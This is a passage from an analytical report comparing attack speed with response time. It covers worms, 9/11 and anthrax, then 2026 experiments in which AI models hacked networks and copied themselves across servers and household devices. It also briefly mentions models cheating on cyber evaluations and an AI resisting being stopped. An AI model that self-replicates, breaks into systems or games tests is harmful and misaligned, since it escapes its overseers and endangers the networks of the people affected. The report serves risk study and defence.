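The best evidence that societies limit damage from worms is that major worms have become rarer. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Security then improved, and Halstead and Righetti count only two data-damaging worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, WannaCry and NotPetya. EternalBlue gave attackers control of a computer with a single exploit, but an attacker would now probably need a chain of three or four to gain the same control.

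This progress may not last. In a preliminary count, they find about one comparably powerful exploit a year in real attacks from 2020 to 2024, and about five in 2025 alone. Patching is also much slower than a worm, even when it goes well. In 2021, owners of Microsoft Exchange email servers patched 80 percent of them within ten days of the release of a fix for flaws that attackers were already using. Ten days is 200 times as long as WannaCry infections took to double. Patches can protect computers against a later worm, but they come too late to prevent most of the damage from one already spreading that fast.

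In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Hutchins similarly argues that worms have spread faster than people could respond for decades, so organisations should make their networks harder to attack instead of relying on faster reactions. He applies this to intrusions by human hackers too. The security company CrowdStrike reported that in 2025 intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first computer or account they had compromised, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. An organisation can take days after the first alert to remove an intruder, partly because the analysts who see the alert often lack the authority to act on it.

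flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* objects that Hutchins accepts these figures while rejecting another from the same company data, but agrees with his advice. Maersk illustrates why organisations don't always follow it. Its IT staff had planned and budgeted for a safer network before the attack, but the company never carried out the work, which did not count towards its IT executives' bonuses.

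### 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, hijacked planes hit the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46 and 9:03 and the Pentagon, near Washington, at 9:37. The attacks killed almost 3,000 people. The hijackers relied partly on surprise. Earlier hijackers had usually wanted to use hostages to bargain, so airlines had taught their crews to cooperate.

United Airlines Flight 93 left Newark late, at 8:42. About 40 minutes after the first crash, its pilots received a dispatcher's warning to beware of intruders in the cockpit. CBS News reports that none of the other hijacked planes received such a warning. The puzzled pilots asked for confirmation, and the hijackers attacked two minutes later.

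The passengers were quicker to understand what was happening. According to the 9/11 Commission, quoted in Vision's *9/11 Timeline*, they discussed the World Trade Center attacks with people on the ground in at least five phone calls. One caller said that the passengers had voted on whether to rush the hijackers. They attacked at 9:57, 29 minutes after the hijacking and 71 minutes after the first crash. The Commission concluded that they did not get into the cockpit, but that the hijackers crashed the plane because of the revolt. It came down in Pennsylvania at 10:03, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, killing everyone on board.

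The September 11 hijackers' method depended on passengers' cooperation, and it stopped working in little more than an hour, without any instruction from the government. That was still too late for the first three targets. The passengers' response on Flight 93 also depended on the plane's late departure and on working phones. If all four hijackings had happened at the same time, they would have had no earlier attack to learn from.

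Evacuation probably saved many more lives. The World Trade Center towers stood for 56 and 102 minutes after the planes hit them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that about 87 percent of the people inside escaped, including more than 99 percent of those below the floors where the planes struck. The death toll therefore reflects a largely successful response. If the towers had collapsed sooner, the same attack could have killed thousands more people.

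### The anthrax letters

Someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations in September 2001 and to two senators in October. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Anthrax very rarely passes from person to person, so cases did not multiply while officials worked out what was happening. People who inhale the spores usually have several days before they fall ill, and antibiotics taken in that time can prevent the disease.

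The anthrax letter sent to Senator Tom Daschle in 2001 shows how much prompt treatment mattered. His staff opened it on 15 October, saw the powder and began taking antibiotics almost immediately, and none of them developed anthrax. The letter had already passed through the Brentwood mail centre in Washington, but officials believed that a sealed envelope would not endanger the people who handled it. They did not close the centre until 21 October, about nine days after the letter went through. Four of its workers caught inhalational anthrax, and two died.

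Health officials eventually advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days. Fewer than half completed the course, but none of them is known to have developed anthrax. Brookmeyer and Blades estimated in *Prevention of Inhalational Anthrax in the U.S. Outbreak* (2002) that the antibiotics prevented about nine cases. That is a large number compared with the 11 inhalational cases that occurred, but it is weak evidence of how well antibiotics would limit an attack that exposed a whole city, where officials would have to supply millions of people within days.

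The police response to the anthrax letters was far slower. The Federal Bureau of Investigation did not publicly name its suspect, the army scientist Bruce Ivins, until 2008, after he had killed himself. An independent scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. The letters had stopped in 2001, so the investigation did not end the campaign.

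### Reaction time compared with attack time

| Attack | How fast the damage came | Time until people responded | What the response achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Most vulnerable computers infected in 10 minutes | Up to an hour | Less congestion, almost no infections prevented |
| WannaCry | About 20 hours to infect every vulnerable computer, if growth had continued | 6 to 7 hours | Stopped nearly all further damage, through a flaw in the worm |
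| NotPetya at Maersk | Most damage within an hour | About 2 hours to disconnect | Shortened the outage |
| 11 September | 51 minutes from the first crash to the third | 71 minutes from the first crash to the Flight 93 revolt | Protected the fourth target |
| Anthrax, Daschle's office | Several days from exposure to illness | The same day | Nobody fell ill |
| Anthrax, Brentwood | Several days from exposure to illness | About 9 days | Too late for four workers |

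In each case, how much damage people could prevent depended on how much had yet to occur when they acted. How severe or frightening the attack was made little difference. Slammer's victims would not have had more time to respond if they had taken it more seriously. Daschle's staff had days to spare and needed only to know what was in the envelope.

WannaCry is the only one of the three worms that people stopped before it infected most of its potential targets. Without the kill switch, they would have had to persuade thousands of organisations to disconnect their computers that same evening. Neino complained that even with it in place, nobody had communicated a clear course of action.

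### Attackers who change their methods

Terrorists can respond to new security measures by changing their methods or targets. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied transnational terrorism between 1968 and 1988. After American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations became more common. Stronger security at American embassies similarly led to fewer attacks on the buildings but more assassinations of officials outside them.

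Counting only the attacks that a measure prevents therefore overstates its benefit, because it leaves out the attacks that replace them. For the most extreme events, what matters is how many people the replacement attacks can kill. A society gains a great deal if attackers who might have killed thousands turn to kidnapping instead, even if the number of attacks stays the same. But attackers can also switch to a deadlier method. Airport screening concentrated on guns and bombs, and the hijackers of 2001 got through with short knives, some of which the rules allowed. They then used the planes as weapons.

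Airline passengers also learned to resist attackers. In December 2001, a man tried to light explosives in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami, and passengers and crew overpowered him. In 2009, people on a flight to Detroit overpowered a man with a bomb in his underwear. In both cases the bomb failed to go off properly, which gave them a chance to act.

### Harm caused by the response

After the 11 September attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving the same distance is far more dangerous. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths over the following year, about half the number killed in the attacks. The estimate depends on how many people would have died on the roads anyway, and other researchers dispute the explanation. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (Su, Tran and colleagues,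 2009) found an increase in road deaths only in the northeastern states, near the attacks, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

Military responses can do far more harm than the attacks that prompted them. Within a month of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan to destroy al-Qaeda, the group responsible. The war that followed lasted almost twenty years and killed many times more people than the attacks had. Whether or not the war prevented other attacks, anyone measuring the total harm from 11 September has to decide how much of it to include. Record-keepers usually count only the deaths in the attack itself, so their figures leave out the harm that a response can add to the largest events.

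Defending a computer network can also disrupt legitimate use. Administrators could block Slammer's traffic without much harm because little else used the same channel. *Slammer Worm Dissection* warns that if the worm had used the channel that carries ordinary web traffic, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm. Disconnecting a company's network stops much of the company's work along with the worm, so managers who aren't sure an attack is serious have a reason to wait. MalwareTech observes that organisations often leave stolen passwords active because changing them would interrupt someone's work.

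## Experiments with AI systems as attackers and defenders

The worms of 2003 and 2017 used a few methods that their authors chose in advance. Defenders could make a computer immune by patching the right flaw, and WannaCry repeated its author's mistake on every machine it reached. An AI model can examine each machine and try something else when one approach fails. In 2026 several research teams measured how well this works, often using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their experiments provide evidence about the size of the susceptible pool and the time available to react, but much less about caution or mobilisation, because nobody in them was trying to stop the attack.

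### A worm that adapts to each machine

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a worm driven by an open-weight language model into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices, and the researchers had planted at least one security flaw in each. The worm ran without human help in 15 trials of seven days each. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network.

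The AI worm took about five days to reach half of the network. Starting from one machine, it doubled every 30 hours on average, while Halstead and Righetti assume that WannaCry doubled every 1.2 hours. WannaCry replayed the same code against every target, whereas the AI worm had to query its language model hundreds of times per target. Guan and colleagues expect such worms to speed up as hardware and models improve.

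An average doubling time may be the wrong way to describe this growth, because the number of infected machines at first rose roughly linearly, by about three a day, and then more slowly. If growth stayed linear in a large network, each day of delay would add the same number of infections instead of multiplying them, and a slow response would lead to far less damage. But 33 machines are too few to show whether growth would stay linear. The copies divided the targets among themselves and soon had few left, while copies on a larger network would have many more to attack.

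The worm's spread later slowed, much as an epidemic slows among people who differ in susceptibility. Only 44 percent of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but other copies of the worm could try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, four attempts per machine would be enough to take 90 percent of machines. The worm took only 70 percent in a week, partly because some machines were much harder to take than others.

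### Why one patch may not be enough

A single patch protected a computer against WannaCry's exploit, but the AI worm could use many flaws, including weak passwords and bad settings that no software update fixes. Averaged over machines, it succeeded about as often against such general weaknesses (55 percent) as against specific, documented software flaws (52 percent).

The table shows how much this could matter for worms that can use one, three or ten flaws, assuming that every machine starts with all of them and that owners fix each flaw independently.

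| Share of machines on which owners fix each flaw | Still open to a worm with 1 flaw | With 3 flaws | With 10 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

In practice, missed fixes are correlated, because an owner who neglects one update usually neglects others. If the same tenth of machines missed every fix, only 10 percent of machines would be vulnerable, however many flaws the worm could use. The real share is probably between 10 percent and the 65 percent in the table, depending on how well people maintain their machines.

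The experiment can't narrow that range, because the researchers put a usable flaw on every machine. They also let every machine connect to every other machine and installed no security software. A real company would have some machines with no usable flaw and barriers between parts of its network. The experiment shows that an AI worm can use many kinds of flaw, but it doesn't measure how many real machines have one.

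Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that basic weaknesses are common. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details. These incidents don't show what share of systems the models could have reached.

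Unlike older worms, an AI worm also needs a machine powerful enough to run its model. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with suitable processors. The other infected machines sent their queries to a copy of the model running elsewhere. In the main runs, the researchers supplied the computing power from a shared pool, so the measured speed may be higher than a real attacker would achieve. In a separate test with real processors, the worm set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

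That dependence gives defenders another way to stop the spread, which is to disconnect every computer running the model for the worm. The remaining copies could then no longer work out how to attack anything. Guan and colleagues point out that disconnecting only some of these computers would not be enough, because the others take over the work and can reinfect cleaned machines.

### Low success rates don't guarantee that spread stops

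Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether a model could break into a server, copy an AI model onto it and start the copy running. The researchers, from Palisade Research, gave each server one easily exploited flaw and no extra defences. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single processor, succeeded in 33 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task. A larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, succeeded in 19 percent, or 7 percent if refusals count as failures. Its copies succeeded in 9 percent of attempts against a second server, and copies of those copies succeeded in 6 percent against a third.

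Even these low success rates can sustain an outbreak, because the reproduction number is the success rate multiplied by the number of targets each copy attacks. At 33 percent, a copy that attacks more than three similar servers produces more than one new copy on average. At 6 percent, it has to attack more than 17. Software can keep attacking until it runs out of targets or someone removes it, whereas a patient meets a limited number of people while infectious. Low success rates therefore limit the spread only if weak targets are scarce or defenders act quickly.

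Success rates have also risen fast. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent. These models run on company servers and had no access to their own files, so they copied Qwen's. Their results indicate what open-weight models may be able to do later, but they don't measure how well Claude could copy itself.

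In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per step, with no human help after the start. If every copy had kept attacking new machines at that pace, the number of copies would have doubled with each step, faster than WannaCry's assumed rate. But the researchers had given each copy the next server's address and made sure the server was vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. Finding such servers on the internet could take much longer.

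The size of AI models is another obstacle. A 100-gigabyte model is about 250 million times larger than the 404 bytes Slammer needed. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network to look suspicious. A worm like Guan and colleagues' would need fewer such transfers, because most of its copies can share a model running on another machine. Detecting the transfers also depends on somebody monitoring the network, which may be least likely where security is worst.

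### Small models on household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic warn that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap devices that hardly anyone monitors, such as smart ovens and unbranded TV boxes. They expect the spread to be slow, with a doubling time of days, but hard to stop because there is no central point to shut off.

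Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes Anthropic experiments that tested parts of this scenario. The researchers split a model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran, but slowly. In a separate test, they planted an AI worm in a simulated network of eight devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but could not complete the whole process. The researchers estimated from past progress that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

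Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines open without a login. He is right that the network test doesn't show small models breaking into protected devices and spreading by themselves, but it does show that a larger model can do the copying once access is easy, and many household devices have poor security.

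Suppose the number of infected devices doubles every three days. It would then take two months to grow from one device to a million, which would give defenders far more time than they had against Slammer or WannaCry. To make the number fall, people would have to clean or disconnect each infected device within 4.3 days on average, and they could be too slow. Owners might not notice a problem with a TV box for years, and a device that is only restarted could be infected again, like a person who recovers without immunity. Internet providers could block infected devices without waiting for their owners, but they would first have to recognise the traffic.

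### A well-defended network with nobody watching

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested whether AI models can break into a network that follows good security practice. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working without human help, broke in on every completed run. The figures in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

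| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Progress has been very fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI test, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

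The test measures how well precautions work with nobody backing them up. Zero Energy suggests that making networks harder to attack, as Marcus Hutchins advises, will not be enough against the strongest models if attackers can use them freely. The test doesn't show that precautions are useless, since they may have slowed the attack from one hour to 15. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using it this way.

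At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for attacks on about 6,000 networks at once. Rebuilding Maersk's systems alone took up to 600 people after NotPetya, so attacks on that scale could exhaust emergency help even if none spread from one company to another.

For now, companies' safeguards and access controls limit most attackers' use of the strongest models. Open-weight models have no such protection once downloaded. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear between March and June 2027. The gap gives a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare, though AISI cautioned that its measurement doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps in capability since Mythos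 Preview.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

When a software company releases a patch, it also tells attackers that a flaw exists. Guan and colleagues tested whether an AI worm could exploit such disclosures by adding three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the worm's model had finished training. They gave the worm the public advisories, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The worm did not discover the flaws itself, and for two of the three it had public instructions for exploiting them. But it could use new information without anyone retraining the model or rewriting the worm.

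The sooner attackers can exploit a flaw, the more vulnerable systems they find. In 2021, owners patched 80 percent of Microsoft Exchange servers in ten days. If they patched the same share of the remaining unpatched servers each day, 85 percent were still vulnerable after one day and 45 percent after five. An attacker ready after one day would then have found about four times as many vulnerable servers as one who needed ten. Defenders had about two months to install the patch before the WannaCry worm appeared, and many still had not done so.

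However, patching during an attack is more useful against a slower worm. Ten days is only eight doubling times for a worm that doubles every 30 hours, compared with about 200 for WannaCry, so patches could protect many machines from the slower worm if they covered the flaws it used. Any one patch protects less against the AI worm, but defenders have more time to install several.

AI can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested how well AI models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy tasks and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any tasks in the most difficult category. A software company could use the same ability to check its own products before releasing them. AISI has used AI models to look for bad settings on its own research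 platform.

Automated systems can also fix flaws quickly. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, they found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. Planted flaws may be easier to fix than real ones, but even a much longer time would be short compared with ten days.

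Those ten days began when Microsoft released its patches, so they do not include the time spent writing them. Owners had to learn of the patches, check that they would not break anything, and find a time to restart their servers. An AI system that writes patches in minutes would not shorten this delay unless owners also let software test and install them automatically. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants organisations to patch in hours. That would be a far greater change for most organisations than for the companies that write the patches.

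Evidence from real attacks is still limited and has changed quickly. By September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, but that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits the experiments, in which attackers often needed only old and basic flaws. The NCSC did not give a count of attacks, so it is unclear whether the damage has grown or better patching has limited it.

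### How much time defenders would have

AISI says its simulated networks lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. Guan and colleagues' network and Palisade's servers had no active defenders either. The experiments therefore measure how much time defenders would have to react, but not whether they would succeed.

In the random-stopping model, where reaction times are exponentially distributed, the tail exponent falls to 1 when the average reaction time reaches 1.44 doubling times. The table applies this threshold to the speeds above, on the generous assumption that growth is exponential and targets are plentiful.

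| Attack | Doubling time | Average reaction time at which α falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's chain of servers, if every copy kept attacking | 54 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| WannaCry, as Halstead and Righetti assume | 1.2 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Guan and colleagues' worm | 30 hours | 43 hours |
| Household devices, if numbers double every three days | 3 days | 4.3 days |

If real AI worms resembled the last two rows, a well-organised response could contain them more easily than it could have contained WannaCry. But the fastest AI attack in the table is 80 times as fast as the slowest, mainly because the researchers made different assumptions about how easy targets are to find and take over, so we can't infer a real doubling time from these experiments.

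The average reaction time also includes the time before anyone notices. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have hidden their worm, and it produced regular traces that security software could look for. An attacker would have a strong reason to hide it. Irregular has tested some of the skills involved, including avoiding detection, in a set of 22 smaller tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, but that result doesn't show how long it could stay hidden from a competent security team.

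Defenders who notice an attack still have to stop it. Organisations can take days after an alert to remove a human intruder, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to get through Zero Energy. Software could isolate a suspicious machine within seconds, but a false alarm might shut down a hospital's records or a factory. Attackers lose little when their AI systems make mistakes. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks would probably grow as a result.

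This imbalance depends on rules that people can change. A company could decide in advance which machines its software may disconnect without human approval, and design its systems so that losing those machines does little harm.

### Why biology is different

Epidemics have not sped up in a comparable way. An epidemic's doubling time depends on how quickly the pathogen multiplies in the body, how it passes between people and how often people meet. An AI system that explains laboratory work to an attacker changes none of these for a given pathogen. AI could still help someone choose or design a different pathogen that spreads faster or stays hidden for longer.

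AI could have more effect on who is able to attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 who could use AI models completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole set, but with only nine successes in total, it could not rule out that AI doubled their chances. The models dated from mid-2025 and are much weaker than current ones, and the trial did not test whether AI helps trained biologists.

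Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

If AI doubled the number of people able to cause an epidemic and changed nothing else, epidemics of every size from deliberate attacks would become twice as common. The tail exponent, α, and society's ability to stop each epidemic would stay the same. If AI instead helped a single attacker release a disease in ten places at once, the epidemic would get a head start of 3.3 doublings, or ten days if cases double every three days. If that made every death toll ten times as high and α were 0.5, tolls above any given size would become about three times as common, at least for sizes well below the limit set by population.

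AI might also help defenders by helping to develop tests, drugs and vaccines faster. A test that is ready ten days sooner could cancel out the head start from ten releases, if health workers could use it at once. In the earlier example of an epidemic on a plateau, with a country losing 200 people a day, every 100 days saved in delivering a vaccine would prevent about 20,000 deaths. But people still have to run trials, build factories and give the injections. If AI speeds up only vaccine design, it may save little time, because scientists designed some COVID-19 vaccines within days and the rest of the process took most of a year.

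Nobody knows whether faster tests and vaccines would outweigh an increase in the number of attackers.

### What it would take to test the response

A more informative cyber experiment would run the same attack with and without a security team, and record when the team noticed the attack, when it was allowed to act and when the spread stopped. The slowest responses would matter most, because rare long delays cause the heavy tail in the random-stopping model. Researchers would need many runs to observe them. If defenders fail badly one time in 20, there is a 46 percent chance that 15 runs, the number Guan and colleagues did, will include no such failure. If they fail badly one time in 100, researchers would need about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

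Researchers would also have to check how each attack succeeded. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a mistake in the test can appear more capable than it would be against a real company.

Even a perfect simulation of a company network would leave out most of society. Researchers could use it to measure how fast a security team disconnects a server, but not whether a government would order thousands of companies to shut down, whether the companies would obey, or how long the public would put up with the disruption. A laboratory trial of novices has the same limitation, because the people who would have to respond to an epidemic take no part in it. These experiments can show that an attack would leave too little time for a particular response, but they can't show that a society with enough time would carry it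 out.

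## Forecasts, surveys and crisis exercises

Researchers cannot run an experiment to see how a whole society would respond to an engineered epidemic or a destructive AI worm, so they have asked informed people what they expect and put officials through simulated crises. The answers are guesses, sometimes from very few people, but they show how much protection those people expect from a response.

### How much worse AI could make computer worms

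Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one people answered in July and August 2025. Seventeen answered a second wave that ended in January 2026, but only four of those were cybersecurity experts.

Respondents had to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. Such an exploit, like the leaked code behind WannaCry, gives an attacker control of a widely used kind of computer without its user doing anything. In the default scenario, anyone could download the AI model, and it had no safeguards. The table gives the median answers for 2026.

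| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that costs at least $10 billion, if AI stopped improving | 12% | 5% |
| The same chance, if AI had this ability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms, if AI stopped improving | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage, if AI had this ability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Much of the expected damage comes from outcomes that respondents thought very unlikely. Before allowing for better AI, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that worms would cost between $100 million and $1 billion in 2026, and about a 0.1 percent chance that they would cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, the first adds about $60 million to the expected damage and the second about $3 billion.

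Halstead and Righetti find the totals in the third row implausible, because worms have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. But seventeen years of records would probably not include a loss that happens once in a thousand years. The main disagreement may be about whether the damage has a limit. Halstead and Righetti put a rough upper bound of $150 billion on the damage from a single worm, which would make a trillion-dollar year close to impossible.

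They also built their own risk model, which covers only the first major attack. Later attacks are harder to predict, because the first could prompt better security or inspire imitators. In this model, the new AI ability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the damage expected before society has learned anything from an AI-enabled worm.

### Would a four-month head start be enough?

The survey also asked about giving four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers the unrestricted model four months before everyone else, so that defenders had a head start. The median respondent in each surveyed group thought this would reduce the risk, but individuals disagreed widely about how much. Some doubted that four months was long enough to find and fix so many flaws. Others argued that releasing the model afterwards would undo most of the benefit.

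Halstead and Righetti's estimates suggest that a four-month head start would help defenders with patching but not with deeper improvements. They think it plausible that owners install 90 percent of patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months. Developers can also use AI to remove flaws before they release new software, but the benefit would take about six to twelve months to appear, as people replace their old versions. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so defenders may get a similar head start anyway if developers give them access to the closed models.

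The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined ability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, though another part of the same report gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think these dates are too late. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181. Mythos also wrote trial exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Even an owner who installs patches within a day would be too slow against an attacker that fast.

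### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought no model would do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

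Taken literally, the median expert's forecast is therefore now 1.5 percent. The experts may not stand by that number, since they were imagining an ability they thought was years away. An AI model that does well on a written test may also help an attacker less than they assumed. In the later trial with 153 novices, AI models gave no clear advantage in a real laboratory.

The experts expected safeguards to remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Their median forecast was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if developers also kept model weights private and protected the models against misuse, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These safeguards would work by preventing attacks, so they would make epidemics of every size rarer but would not help anyone stop one that had begun.

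GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by lone individuals and reaches similar numbers. If AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make such a virus and helped them plan attacks, the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1 percent. The report equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Expected deaths depend as much on that average as on the probability, and the average depends on the rare, most deadly epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb's fit to historical epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths gives an average of 20 million.

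The experts' forecasts have the same gap, because they don't distinguish between epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. With a tail exponent of 0.5, about one in 220 such epidemics would reach 5 billion deaths. With an exponent of 1, only one in 50,000 would.

### How steeply forecasters expect the risk to fall

An earlier tournament came closer to asking about the most extreme outcomes. In 2022 the institute asked superforecasters and specialists in biological risk how likely an engineered pathogen was to kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and how likely one was to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median forecasts in the first two rows of the table, and the third row is derived from them.

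| Engineered pathogen, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.8% | 3% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |
| Implied share of such catastrophes that end in extinction | 1 in 80 | 1 in 3 |

The experts' probability of catastrophe is four times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction is a hundred times as high. Extinction means about ten times as many deaths as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so the experts' probabilities fall with the death toll roughly like a power law with an exponent of 0.5, and the superforecasters' like one with an exponent of 1.9. In effect, the superforecasters expect something to stop most catastrophes from killing everyone, and the experts mostly don't.

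Only seven experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some participants because of their interest in existential risk, so the results may not reflect what most specialists believe. Debate on related questions didn't bring the groups closer to agreement. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters had cut their extinction estimate roughly tenfold, while the experts had raised theirs slightly.

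Forecasters explicitly allowed for better responses to natural diseases. Teams often started from a historical rate that implied a 20 to 24 percent chance of a disease killing more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100. The final medians were 3.6 percent for superforecasters and 8.1 percent for experts. The most common reason for going below the historical rate was progress in medicine and other technology. That progress is real, but the historical rate already reflects past responses, so the superforecasters' roughly sixfold reduction is justified only if responses have improved that much since. Responses can also get worse. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the US government laid off nearly a quarter of its health department's staff in 2025.

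*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers AI-related catastrophes of every kind. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, the figure was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. By these forecasts, the smaller event is only 12 to 62 times as likely as the larger one. With a tail exponent of 0.5, an event with at least 800 million deaths would be 4,000 times rarer than one with at least 50.

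The comparison is rough, since an event can meet the first definition through financial damage alone, and people struggle to estimate small probabilities. Many forecasters may also think of the catastrophe as a different kind of event, such as an AI system that resists being stopped, rather than a larger version of an ordinary accident. Even so, forecasters who believed that societies reliably stop disasters from growing would have answered differently.

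In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into requiring protection.

### Officials rehearse a pandemic

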